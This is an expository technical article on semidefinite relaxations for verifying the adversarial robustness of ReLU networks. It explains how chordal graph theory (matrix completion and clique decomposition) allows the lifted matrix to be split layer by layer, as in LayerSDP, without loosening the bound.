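# Splitting large semidefinite relaxations for neural network verification into smaller blocks

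## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxation

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one by one can't prove this. For example, an image classifier may label a picture correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. If a search for such an altered picture (an adversarial example) fails, a better search might still find one. One way to prove that the network is correct on the whole set is to write its worst behaviour as an optimisation problem and compute a bound on the optimal value.

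A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints on a matrix that must also be positive semidefinite (defined below). *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes SDPs as giving one of the tightest convex approximations of a network, but says that state-of-the-art verifiers seldom use them. The usual explanation is that the matrix has a row for every neuron, and solvers slow down badly as it grows.

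### Networks, robustness and the margin

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Write x₀ for the input vector and xᵢ for the vector of neuron values in layer i. Each layer multiplies the previous values by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

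zᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ,  xᵢ₊₁ = max(zᵢ₊₁, 0).

Here z is the pre-activation and x is the activation. After the last hidden layer, one more linear step produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Now fix an input x̄ that the network classifies correctly, and a radius ε. The network is robust at x̄ if every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x̄ gets the same label. To check this against one rival class, take the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the rival's, and minimise it over all permitted inputs. Call the minimum γ\*. If γ\* is positive, no permitted input makes the rival win. A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations per image. (Some papers flip the sign and maximise the rival's lead, which changes nothing of substance.)

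Computing γ\* exactly is hard because the ReLU makes the set of possible neuron values non-convex. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, point out that the problem is NP-complete, so exact verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. A relaxation replaces the non-convex set with a larger convex one, which contains all the values the network can produce and possibly some it cannot. Minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxed value γ satisfies γ ≤ γ\*.

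If γ > 0, then γ\* > 0 too, and the network is provably robust at x̄. If γ ≤ 0, the network may have an adversarial example, or the minimiser may be a combination of neuron values that no input produces, and we can't tell which from γ alone. For example, if the true margin is 0.4, a relaxation that returns 0.1 proves robustness, but one that returns −0.2 proves nothing, even though the network is robust. A loose relaxation can therefore miss a proof of robustness, but it can't produce a false one. Any method that reduces the computation a relaxation needs should be judged by how much it loosens the bound.

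### From ReLU to a matrix

The semidefinite relaxation of ReLU networks treated here comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It begins with an exact rewriting. The equation x = max(z, 0) holds precisely when

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0.

The last condition forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the first two force it to be at least as large as both. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on a neuron can also be written as the quadratic constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For the input layer, the bounds are x̄ − ε and x̄ + ε. For the hidden layers, a verifier first computes rough bounds with a fast method such as interval arithmetic, which carries the smallest and largest possible values forward one layer at a time.

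The verification problem is now a quadratic program with a linear objective, and it is exactly as hard as before. The next step, called lifting, introduces a new variable for every product of two neuron values. A tiny network shows how. Let x₀ be a single number between l₀ and u₀, and let

x₁ = max(w₀x₀ + b₀, 0),  x₂ = max(w₁x₁ + b₁, 0).

Stack the constant 1 and the three values into a vector v = (1, x₀, x₁, x₂) and form P = vvᵀ, the lifted matrix:

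| | 1 | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
| x₀ | x₀ | x₀² | x₀x₁ | x₀x₂ |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₀x₁ | x₁² | x₁x₂ |
| x₂ | x₂ | x₀x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₂² |

Write P[x₀x₁] for the entry that stands for the product x₀x₁, and so on. Every constraint then becomes linear in the entries of P:

- Input bound: P[x₀²] ≤ (l₀ + u₀)P[x₀] − l₀u₀.
- First neuron: P[x₁] ≥ 0, P[x₁] ≥ w₀P[x₀] + b₀, and P[x₁²] = w₀P[x₀x₁] + b₀P[x₁].
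- Bound on the first neuron: P[x₁²] ≤ (l₁ + u₁)P[x₁] − l₁u₁.
- Second neuron: P[x₂] ≥ 0, P[x₂] ≥ w₁P[x₁] + b₁, and P[x₂²] = w₁P[x₁x₂] + b₁P[x₂].
- Normalisation: the top left entry equals 1.

The objective is a multiple of P[x₂] plus a constant, so it is also linear. The only remaining difficulty is the requirement that P has the form vvᵀ.

The requirement that P = vvᵀ can be split into two conditions, that P is positive semidefinite and that it has rank one. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, when yᵀMy ≥ 0 for every vector y. The matrix vvᵀ always satisfies this, because yᵀvvᵀy is the square of vᵀy. It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Any positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in the top left corner must in turn equal vvᵀ for some v that starts with 1. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, but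 the rank-one matrices don't, because the average of two of them usually has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore keep P ⪰ 0 and drop the rank condition, which leaves an SDP.

Every true run of the network still corresponds to a permitted P, so the bound is safe. If the solver returns a unique optimal P of rank one, the bound is exact and the first column of P, which is v itself, contains the worst input. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a least-squares variant of the attack problem and proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually loose.

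### The program and its dual

Every SDP comes with a partner. In the standard form that Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, use, the primal program minimises ⟨C, X⟩ over matrices X ⪰ 0 that satisfy ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ = bₖ for each k. The bracket means the sum of the products of matching entries, and inequalities fit this form after the addition of nonnegative slack variables. The dual program chooses one multiplier yₖ per constraint so as to maximise Σ bₖyₖ, on condition that the matrix Z = C − Σ yₖAₖ is positive semidefinite. For any permitted X and y,

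⟨C, X⟩ − Σ bₖyₖ = ⟨Z, X⟩ ≥ 0,

because two positive semidefinite matrices always have a nonnegative inner product. So each permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the primal.

In verification, the primal program searches for the worst behaviour, real or fictitious, and the dual searches for a proof that no behaviour is worse than a certain bound. The dual is convenient because any feasible multipliers that give a positive objective value complete the proof, even if the solver stops early. The dual's condition on Z is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the decision variables to be positive or negative semidefinite. Some verifiers, such as DeepSDP, start from their own LMI rather than from the lifted matrix.

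The primal and dual optimal values are equal when both programs are strictly feasible. For the primal, this means that some feasible X has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues found that strict feasibility often fails for deep networks, which hurts solver performance.

### What the semidefinite constraint adds

The natural competitor is the triangle relaxation, which treats each ReLU separately. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle:

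x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

All three conditions are linear, so the result is a linear program (LP), which is far easier to solve than an SDP. For a single neuron, no convex relaxation in z and x is tighter. Yet when Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best layer-by-layer relaxation exactly in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, the gap between what it could verify and what attacks could achieve hardly narrowed. They called this a convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with tighter linear inequalities that treat a neuron as a function of all its inputs rather than of z alone. The semidefinite relaxation overcomes it by relating neurons to one another.

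Raghunathan and colleagues explain the comparison geometrically. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so the relaxation in effect replaces each neuron value by a vector and the constant 1 by a unit vector e. The "value" of a neuron is the component of its vector along e. The rank-one constraint would force all the vectors onto a single line, but the relaxation drops it. The condition x(x − z) = 0 then makes the vector x perpendicular to x − z, which places x on the sphere that has z as a diameter. The component of x along e is therefore at most half the sum of z's component along e and z's length, so a longer z allows larger false values.

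For a single neuron this does worse than the triangle. Take an input z between −4 and 1, feed it straight into a ReLU, and consider the matrix below:

| | 1 | z | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This matrix is positive semidefinite and satisfies every lifted constraint, so the SDP allows an output of 1 at input 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle relaxation allows at most 0.8. Brown and colleagues explain that such errors arise because a positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and the constraints apply only to the sum. Here the pieces come from the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The value of x(x − z) is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. These add to zero, as the relaxation requires, although neither piece satisfies the ReLU constraint on its own.

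With two neurons the ranking reverses. Raghunathan and colleagues consider inputs a and b, each between −ε and ε, and the neurons p = max(a + b, 0) and q = max(a − b, 0). They seek an upper bound on p + q, whose true maximum is 2ε. In the triangle relaxation, each pre-activation ranges from −2ε to 2ε independently of the other. At a = ε and b = 0, each neuron can therefore take the value 1.5ε, which gives a bound of 3ε.

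In the SDP, a and b are vectors of length at most ε. The sphere argument gives p + q at most the component of a along e plus half of |a + b| + |a − b|. If both of these lengths could reach 2ε, the bound would be 3ε again. They can't, because the parallelogram law says

|a + b|² + |a − b|² = 2|a|² + 2|b|² ≤ 4ε².

The two lengths therefore add up to at most 2√2ε, and the SDP's bound is (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε. The improvement from 3ε comes entirely from the two neurons sharing their inputs, which the triangle relaxation has no variable to represent.

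The SDP bound's advantage over the LP bound can grow with network size. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, random weights of ±1, and the sum of all neurons as the objective. They prove that the LP bound is at least md/2, while with high probability the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the LP bound therefore grows at least as fast as d², and the SDP bound no faster than d¹·⁵. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the theorem is at best suggestive of how the bounds compare in practice.

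Their experiments used 1,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. The table gives the share of images that each method failed to certify and the share on which a standard gradient-based attack succeeded. The attack's success rate is a lower bound on the failure rate of any sound method.

| Network | Attack succeeds | SDP fails to certify | LP fails to certify |
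|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with a gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| One hidden layer, trained with an LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Three hidden layers, trained against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The LP does well only on the network trained to suit it. The 100% in the last row probably overstates the SDP's advantage over the LP, because both methods used crude interval bounds on the hidden neurons. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues later computed sharper bounds for the same network in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. With these bounds, the LP verified 65 of the first 100 test images. The original SDP's verified rate was 82%.

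Batten and colleagues also found the single-neuron weakness in practice. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original SDP verified fewer images than the plain LP at three of the radii they tried (0.03, 0.035 and 0.04). They addressed this by adding the triangle's upper line to the SDP as a linear constraint, which makes the combined bound at least as good as the SDP or LP bound alone.

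The quadratic bounds on hidden neurons also matter. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, the SDP failed on more than 90% of images. This fits the geometry, since these bounds keep the vectors short. Ueda and colleagues dispute their value, arguing that they make strict feasibility harder to achieve.

### The entry that no constraint uses

In the earlier chain of three values, P is a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix with ten distinct entries, nine of which appear in the lifted constraints or the objective. The remaining entry, P[x₀x₂], does not appear because x₂ depends on x₀ only through x₁, so no equation of the network multiplies x₀ and x₂. Only the condition P ⪰ 0 constrains that entry.

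The same holds at full size. Batten and colleagues observe that each layer depends only on the one before it, so no constraint involves a product of neurons from non-adjacent layers. Their small MNIST network has 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which gives a lifted matrix of side 1 + 784 + 64 + 64 = 913, with 417,241 distinct entries. Of these, 50,176 pair an input pixel with a neuron in the second hidden layer, and no constraint uses any of them. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit of most general-purpose solvers on an ordinary computer at a side of a few hundred, with a few thousand constraints, so even this small network exceeds that limit.

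One could discard the unused entries and keep smaller matrices. In the chain, one 3 by 3 block would cover 1, x₀ and x₁, and another 1, x₁ and x₂. The blocks overlap in the entries for 1, x₁ and x₁², so the smaller program needs equations that force them to agree there. Each block of a positive semidefinite matrix is itself positive semidefinite, so every P that is feasible in the large program gives a pair of blocks that is feasible in the smaller one. The new bound is therefore safe, and it can't be higher than the old one.

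It is less obvious whether the bound can be lower, because positive semidefiniteness ties all the entries of P together, including those that appear in no constraint. Suppose a solver returns two positive semidefinite blocks that agree on their overlap. If the missing entry P[x₀x₂] can always be filled in so that the whole 4 by 4 matrix is positive semidefinite, then every solution of the small program extends to a solution of the large one, and the bound is unchanged. Otherwise, the small program may fail to prove some properties that the large one can prove. In larger networks more entries are missing, and whether P can be split into blocks without changing the bound depends on which ones. Theorems about chordal graphs give the exact condition.

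## When a positive semidefinite matrix can be split into blocks

To use the theorems about chordal graphs, we first need a graph that records which entries of the lifted matrix the program uses.

### Sparsity graphs, cliques and chords

The sparsity graph of a semidefinite program has one vertex for each row of the matrix, and an edge between two vertices wherever the objective or a constraint uses the corresponding entry. The earlier chain of three neuron values gives four vertices, 1, x₀, x₁ and x₂, with an edge between every pair except x₀ and x₂. A clique is a set of vertices that are all adjacent to one another, and a maximal clique is one that no larger clique contains. The chain's graph has two maximal cliques, {1, x₀, x₁} and {1, x₁, x₂}, which correspond to the two 3 by 3 blocks proposed earlier.

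A chord of a cycle is an edge between two of the cycle's vertices that are not next to each other on it. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord. The chain's graph has one such cycle, 1–x₀–x₁–x₂–1, and the edge between 1 and x₁ is a chord of it, so the graph is chordal. Trees are chordal because they have no cycles, and complete graphs are chordal because they have every possible chord. The smallest graph that isn't chordal is the four-cycle, with vertices 1 to 4 and edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1.

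Adding edges to a graph until it becomes chordal produces a chordal extension. For the four-cycle, adding the edge 2–4 is enough, and the maximal cliques are then {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Adding the edge 1–3 instead would also work. Every graph has at least one chordal extension, because adding all the missing edges makes it chordal, but the only maximal clique is then the whole vertex set, so the matrix isn't split into smaller blocks. Zheng and colleagues note that finding an extension with the fewest added edges is NP-complete, so software relies on heuristics. They also warn that the usual heuristics can produce very large cliques, and the size of the largest clique has the most effect on how much computation the split program needs.

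A clique tree is a tree whose nodes are the maximal cliques of a graph. For example, attaching a further triangle to each side of a triangle with vertices 1, 3 and 5 gives a graph with maximal cliques {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5}. Its clique tree has {1, 3, 5} in the centre, connected to the other three. This tree has the running-intersection property, which means that any vertex shared by two cliques also belongs to every clique on the path between them. For instance, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share vertex 3, which also lies in {1, 3, 5}.

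Vandenberghe and Andersen (2015) explain in *Chordal Graphs and Semidefinite Optimization* that chordal graphs are exactly the graphs that have such a tree. The four-cycle, for example, does not have one. Its maximal cliques are its four edges. If we arrange them in a row as {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 1}, the two at the ends share vertex 1, but neither of the middle two contains it. Every other way of joining these cliques into a tree has the same problem.

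The clique tree also determines which overlap constraints a split needs. In the six-vertex example, each of the three outer cliques shares two vertices, and hence three matrix entries, with the central one, which gives nine equations. Comparing every pair of cliques would give twelve, but the extra three follow from the nine.

### Completing a partly specified matrix

Suppose we know the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix and the entries on the edges of a graph, but not the rest. A completion fills in the missing entries, and we want one that is positive semidefinite. Every clique block of such a completion is itself positive semidefinite, so the known blocks must be positive semidefinite to begin with. Grone and colleagues proved in 1984 that on a chordal graph nothing more is needed:

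A partly specified matrix on a chordal graph has a positive semidefinite completion exactly when its block on every maximal clique is positive semidefinite.

The smallest interesting case has three vertices in a row, a unit diagonal, and known entries a and b:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | t |
| 2 | a | 1 | b |
| 3 | t | b | 1 |

The blocks on {1, 2} and {2, 3} are positive semidefinite when a and b lie between −1 and 1. The determinant of the full matrix is

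(1 − a²)(1 − b²) − (t − ab)²,

so the choice t = ab always gives a positive semidefinite matrix. Other choices work too, as long as t differs from ab by at most the square root of (1 − a²)(1 − b²). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, for example, ab is 0.48 and t can be anything from 0 to 0.96.

We can see geometrically that a valid t always exists. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so the block on {1, 2} describes two unit vectors, and the block on {2, 3} describes two more. Both pairs include a vector for vertex 2. We can rotate one pair until the two copies of that vector coincide, which puts all three vectors in the same space. The inner product of vectors 1 and 3 is then a valid value of t. We can still rotate one pair about the shared vector, which is why t has a range. t equals ab when the parts of vectors 1 and 3 that are perpendicular to vector 2 are also perpendicular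 to each other.

The same argument proves the theorem for any chordal graph. If two blocks agree on their overlap, their vectors for the common vertices have the same inner products, so some rotation or reflection maps one set onto the other. If there are more than two cliques, we can start with any clique in the clique tree and attach neighbouring cliques one at a time. By the running-intersection property, every vertex that a new clique shares with the cliques already attached is also in the clique it attaches to. Aligning the new clique's vectors with that clique's therefore aligns them with all the others.

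This settles the question about the chain. Any two positive semidefinite blocks that agree on the entries for 1, x₁ and x₁² extend to a positive semidefinite 4 by 4 matrix, so the split leaves the bound unchanged. We can even write down a value for the missing entry:

P[x₀x₂] = P[x₀]P[x₂] + (P[x₀x₁] − P[x₀]P[x₁])(P[x₁x₂] − P[x₁]P[x₂]) / (P[x₁²] − P[x₁]²).

If the denominator is zero, both factors in the numerator are also zero, and we omit the fraction. This formula replaces t = ab when the overlap has two vertices. *Matrix completion and semidefinite matrices* (2021) gives a new proof that the general version works for any two overlapping blocks, even when they are only semidefinite.

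The relaxation is exact when the completed matrix P has rank one. Zheng and colleagues cite a 1992 result of Dancis that, on a chordal graph, some completion has a rank no higher than the largest rank among the clique blocks. So if every block that a solver returns has rank one, some completion also has rank one. The blocks then describe a real run of the network, and the bound is exact. Checking this doesn't require building the large matrix.

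### Why a chordless cycle breaks the rule

Now try the same thing on the four-cycle, with a unit diagonal and edge entries 1, 1, 1 and −1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 3 | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | ? | 1 | 1 |

The maximal cliques are the four edges, and each 2 by 2 block is positive semidefinite, but no positive semidefinite completion exists. Two unit vectors with inner product 1 are equal, so vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 would all be equal, but the entry −1 requires vector 4 to be the negative of vector 1.

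A completion can fail to exist even when the blocks are nonsingular. Suppose the edge entries are instead c, c, c and −c, for some c between 0 and 1. Neighbouring vectors then meet at the angle arccos c, except that vectors 4 and 1 meet at 180° − arccos c. This last angle can be at most the sum of the other three, so a completion requires arccos c to be at least 45°, or c ≤ 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. At c = 0.8, every edge block is positive definite but no completion exists.

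The chordal extension fixes this by adding the edge 2–4, which makes the entry for that pair a variable in both 3 by 3 blocks. In the original example, the block on {2, 3, 4} forces this entry to be 1, and the block on {1, 2, 4} forces it to be −1. The overlap constraint requires the two values to be equal, so the solver can detect the contradiction.

By a theorem of Grone and colleagues, as stated in *Operator systems for tolerance relations on finite sets* (2022), a graph is chordal if and only if every partly specified matrix on it with positive semidefinite clique blocks has a positive semidefinite completion. The note *Research problem* measures how badly completion can fail on a graph by its "completion number", the smallest k such that every such matrix has a completion with at most k negative eigenvalues. This number is zero exactly for chordal graphs, and every positive integer is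 the completion number of some graph.

### Splitting a sparse matrix into a sum

The completion theorem suits the lifted matrix, whose unused entries are unknown. A linear matrix inequality needs a different theorem, because its matrix has actual zeros there. In the dual program, for example, Z = C − Σ yₖAₖ is zero in every position where C and all the Aₖ are zero. The relevant result usually carries the name of Agler, who published it with colleagues in 1988, although *Decomposition of arrow type positive semidefinite matrices with application to topology optimization* (2019) credits three groups with independent proofs:

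Suppose every nonzero off-diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix corresponds to an edge of a chordal graph. The matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each with nonzero entries only where the row and column both belong to one maximal clique.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with three vertices in a row:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
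| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The cliques {1, 2} and {2, 3} both contain index 2, so we have to divide the middle diagonal entry between the two blocks. The only division that makes both blocks positive semidefinite gives 0.5 to each. The block on {1, 2} then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the block on {2, 3} has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). If the two corner entries were 3 instead of 2, we could give one block anything from 1/3 to 2/3 and the other block the remainder.

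One direction of the theorem holds for any graph, chordal or not, because a sum of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. The other direction follows from Cholesky factorisation, the version of Gaussian elimination for symmetric matrices. Eliminating a vertex subtracts a rank-one positive semidefinite matrix that involves only that vertex and its neighbours, and leaves a positive semidefinite remainder. In the example, eliminating vertex 1 subtracts the block on {1, 2} and leaves the block on {2, 3}.

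Each subtracted piece generally has nonzero entries between all the neighbours of the eliminated vertex. If those neighbours are already adjacent to one another, the piece fits inside a clique. A graph is chordal exactly when we can eliminate all its vertices in an order that keeps this true at every step, so on a chordal graph we can assign every piece to a maximal clique and add up the pieces for each clique. On the four-cycle, this fails at the first step, because eliminating vertex 1 creates an entry between its neighbours 2 and 4, which are not adjacent. A common way to build a chordal extension is to run the factorisation on the pattern and add an edge wherever a new entry appears. *A clique graph based merging strategy for decomposable SDPs* (2019) starts from such an extension and then merges some of the cliques to save time.

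The four-cycle also supplies a positive semidefinite matrix that no sum of edge blocks can equal:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | √2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | √2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | √2 |

Call this matrix Z. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2√2, each occurring twice, so it is positive semidefinite. Its inner product with the earlier partly specified matrix, whose edge entries are 1, 1, 1 and −1, doesn't depend on the missing entries, because Z is zero there. The diagonal contributes 4√2 and the edges contribute −8, so the inner product is about −2.34. If Z were a sum of positive semidefinite edge blocks, this inner product would be a sum of inner products between positive semidefinite 2 by 2 matrices, none of which can be negative. So Z has no such decomposition.

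Vandenberghe and Andersen give the general version of this construction. For a chordless cycle of k vertices with edge entries ±1 and suitable signs, the matrix with constant diagonal λ is positive semidefinite but cannot be decomposed whenever 2cos(π/k) ≤ λ < 2. This range narrows as the cycle gets longer, starting at √2 for k = 4 and at about 1.90 for k = 10.

### How the two theorems are related

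The calculation with Z is a second proof that the partly specified matrix has no positive semidefinite completion, because two positive semidefinite matrices can't have a negative inner product. For any graph, a partly specified matrix X has such a completion exactly when ⟨X, Z⟩ ≥ 0 for every positive semidefinite Z that is zero off the graph.

On a chordal graph, each such Z is a sum of clique blocks Zₖ. If Xₖ is the block of X on the same clique, then

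⟨X, Z⟩ = Σ ⟨Xₖ, Zₖ⟩.

The right-hand side is nonnegative for all positive semidefinite Zₖ exactly when every Xₖ is positive semidefinite, which is the completion theorem. *Fast ADMM for Semidefinite Programs with Chordal Sparsity* (2016) points out that the derivation can also be reversed, starting from the completion theorem.

Splitting the lifted matrix adds equations that make the blocks equal where they overlap, while splitting a linear matrix inequality adds variables that divide the overlapping entries between the blocks. These variables, on the dual side, are the multipliers of the overlap constraints on the primal side. Zheng and colleagues show that the two split programs are again a primal and dual pair. A paper's choice between them depends mostly on the formulation its verifier starts from. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur,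 2022), for instance, starts from the matrix inequality of DeepSDP and so uses the decomposition theorem.

### From neurons to layers

The chain is a little misleading because it has only one neuron per layer. With wider layers, the sparsity graph of the relaxation usually isn't chordal. For example, if two ReLU neurons p and q both depend on inputs a and b, the lifted constraint for p uses the products pa and pb, and the one for q uses qa and qb. No constraint uses ab or pq, so the cycle a–p–b–q–a has no chord. The constant 1 is adjacent to all four vertices, but its edges aren't chords because it isn't on the cycle.

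Working with groups of rows instead of single rows solves this problem. The groups are the vertices of a smaller graph, which has an edge between two groups if the program uses any entry that links them. Zheng and colleagues show that if this smaller graph is chordal, both theorems hold with one block per maximal clique of groups, where the block contains every row in those groups. Filling in all the entries inside these blocks gives a chordal extension of the original graph. In the example with a, b, p and q, this adds the missing chords ab and pq.

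They give a 9 by 9 pattern that contains a chordless cycle of six vertices. Dividing its rows into three groups of three turns the graph into a short chain and gives two blocks of side 6. A finer division, into groups of sizes 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, also gives a chordal graph, with four blocks of side 5. A pattern can have several valid groupings, and not every chordal extension comes from one. For a feedforward network, the obvious groups are the layers, and the blocks then cover neighbouring layers.

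### A checklist for a lossless split

A split of the lifted matrix leaves the optimal value unchanged if it meets four conditions:

- The graph behind the split is chordal and has an edge for every off-diagonal entry that the objective or a constraint uses.
- Each maximal clique of that graph has its own positive semidefinite block.
- Blocks that are neighbours in the clique tree agree on every entry they share.
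- No constraint, including any that someone adds later to tighten the relaxation, involves an entry outside the cliques.

These are enough because any solution of the split program extends to a feasible solution of the original program with the same objective value. The completion theorem turns the blocks into a full positive semidefinite matrix, and the objective and constraints involve only entries already in the blocks. Conversely, cutting a solution of the original program into blocks gives a solution of the split one.

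A clique is easy to leave out by accident because the other cliques may already cover all the edges. In the six-vertex example, the three outer triangles contain every edge of the central triangle {1, 3, 5}. Suppose the diagonal entries are all 2, the entries for 1–3 and 3–5 are 2, and the entry for 1–5 is 1. Zheng and colleagues choose the remaining entries so that all three outer blocks are positive semidefinite. The central block is not positive semidefinite. If it were, its entries would be the inner products of three vectors, and vector 3 would equal both vector 1 and vector 5, but vectors 1 and 5 would differ. A split without the central block would therefore accept a matrix that has no positive semidefinite completion.

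Dropping an overlap constraint can weaken the bound just as much. One example is minimising X₂₂ for a path on vertices 1, 2 and 3, with X₁₁ and X₁₂ fixed at 1. The block on {1, 2} is positive semidefinite only if X₂₂ ≥ 1, so the true minimum is 1. If the objective uses the copy of X₂₂ in the block on {2, 3} and no constraint makes the two copies equal, the minimum falls to 0.

The condition on later constraints most limits what a verifier can add. On the same three vertices with a unit diagonal, let a = 1 and b = −1. Both blocks are positive semidefinite, but the missing entry must be −1. With an added requirement that this entry be nonnegative, the original program would exclude these blocks, but the split program would still allow them. *Doubly nonnegative relaxations are equivalent to completely positive reformulations* (2019) shows that when all entries must be nonnegative, chordality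 no longer guarantees a valid completion.

In verification, for example, slope constraints use the fact that the slope of an activation function between any two points lies within known limits. They can relate any two neurons in the network, so they multiply values from layers that may be far apart. In *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) leave these constraints out because they would destroy the sparsity and because their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. The alternative is to add the corresponding edges to the graph and accept larger blocks.

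A split that fails the checklist still gives a safe bound, and that bound is not always looser. The theorems guarantee a completion for every matrix on the graph, but a verifier only needs one for an optimal solution of its own program, and many matrices on nonchordal graphs have completions. This is hard to predict. According to *A stronger Sylvester's criterion for positive semidefinite matrices* (2025), it remains unclear how to decide quickly whether a given partly specified matrix on a nonchordal graph has a positive semidefinite completion.

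## Splitting the ReLU relaxation layer by layer

Batten and colleagues' LayerSDP (2021) uses the layers as groups. It changes the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues by splitting the lifted matrix between layers, adding the upper line of the triangle relaxation as a linear constraint, and removing neurons whose output is always zero. The paper presents and tests these changes together, so readers can easily credit the split with benefits that come from the other two.

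### One block for each pair of adjacent layers

For a network with L hidden layers, LayerSDP replaces the lifted matrix P with L smaller matrices P₀, …, P_{L−1}. Each Pᵢ stands for the products of the entries of (1, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), so its side is 1 + nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁, where nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i. Each block is positive semidefinite and has a 1 in its top left corner. The other constraints keep their earlier form, and each one now applies to a single block. For example, the ReLU equations for layer i + 1 become

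diag(Pᵢ[xᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₁ᵀ]) = diag(WᵢPᵢ[xᵢxᵢ₊₁ᵀ]) + bᵢ ⊙ Pᵢ[xᵢ₊₁],

where diag takes the diagonal of a matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The objective uses only P_{L−1}[x_L], from the last block.

Consecutive blocks Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ both have rows and columns for the constant 1 and for layer i + 1. LayerSDP requires the blocks to agree on every entry they share. Any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the top left corner is the average of vvᵀ over some random vector v that starts with 1. So Pᵢ[xᵢ₊₁] contains the means, or first moments, of the neuron values, and Pᵢ[xᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₁ᵀ] contains the averages of their products, or second moments. The overlap constraints therefore make neighbouring blocks agree on all first and second moments of the layer they share.

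A shared layer of n neurons has n first moments and n(n + 1)/2 distinct second moments, so it needs n(n + 3)/2 overlap equations, or 2,144 for 64 neurons and 20,300 for 200 neurons.

On the small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the undivided matrix has side 913, and the two blocks have sides 849 and 129. The larger block is almost as big as the original because it still contains all 784 pixels. Splitting helps more in deeper networks. With six hidden layers of 100 neurons, the undivided matrix would have side 1,385, while the split would give one block of side 885 and five of side 201.

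Batten and colleagues point out that a block may also cover more than two layers. In the six-layer example, merging two neighbouring blocks of side 201 gives one of side 301 and removes 5,150 overlap equations. The bound stays the same, so merging only affects how fast the solver runs.

### Why the bound stays the same

Proposition 3 of the paper shows that LayerSDP has the same optimal value as the undivided program with the same linear constraints. By the completion theorem, it's enough to check the four conditions for a lossless split. One is that every entry the program uses lies inside some block, which holds because no constraint links non-adjacent layers. The other three concern the graph, its cliques and the overlaps.

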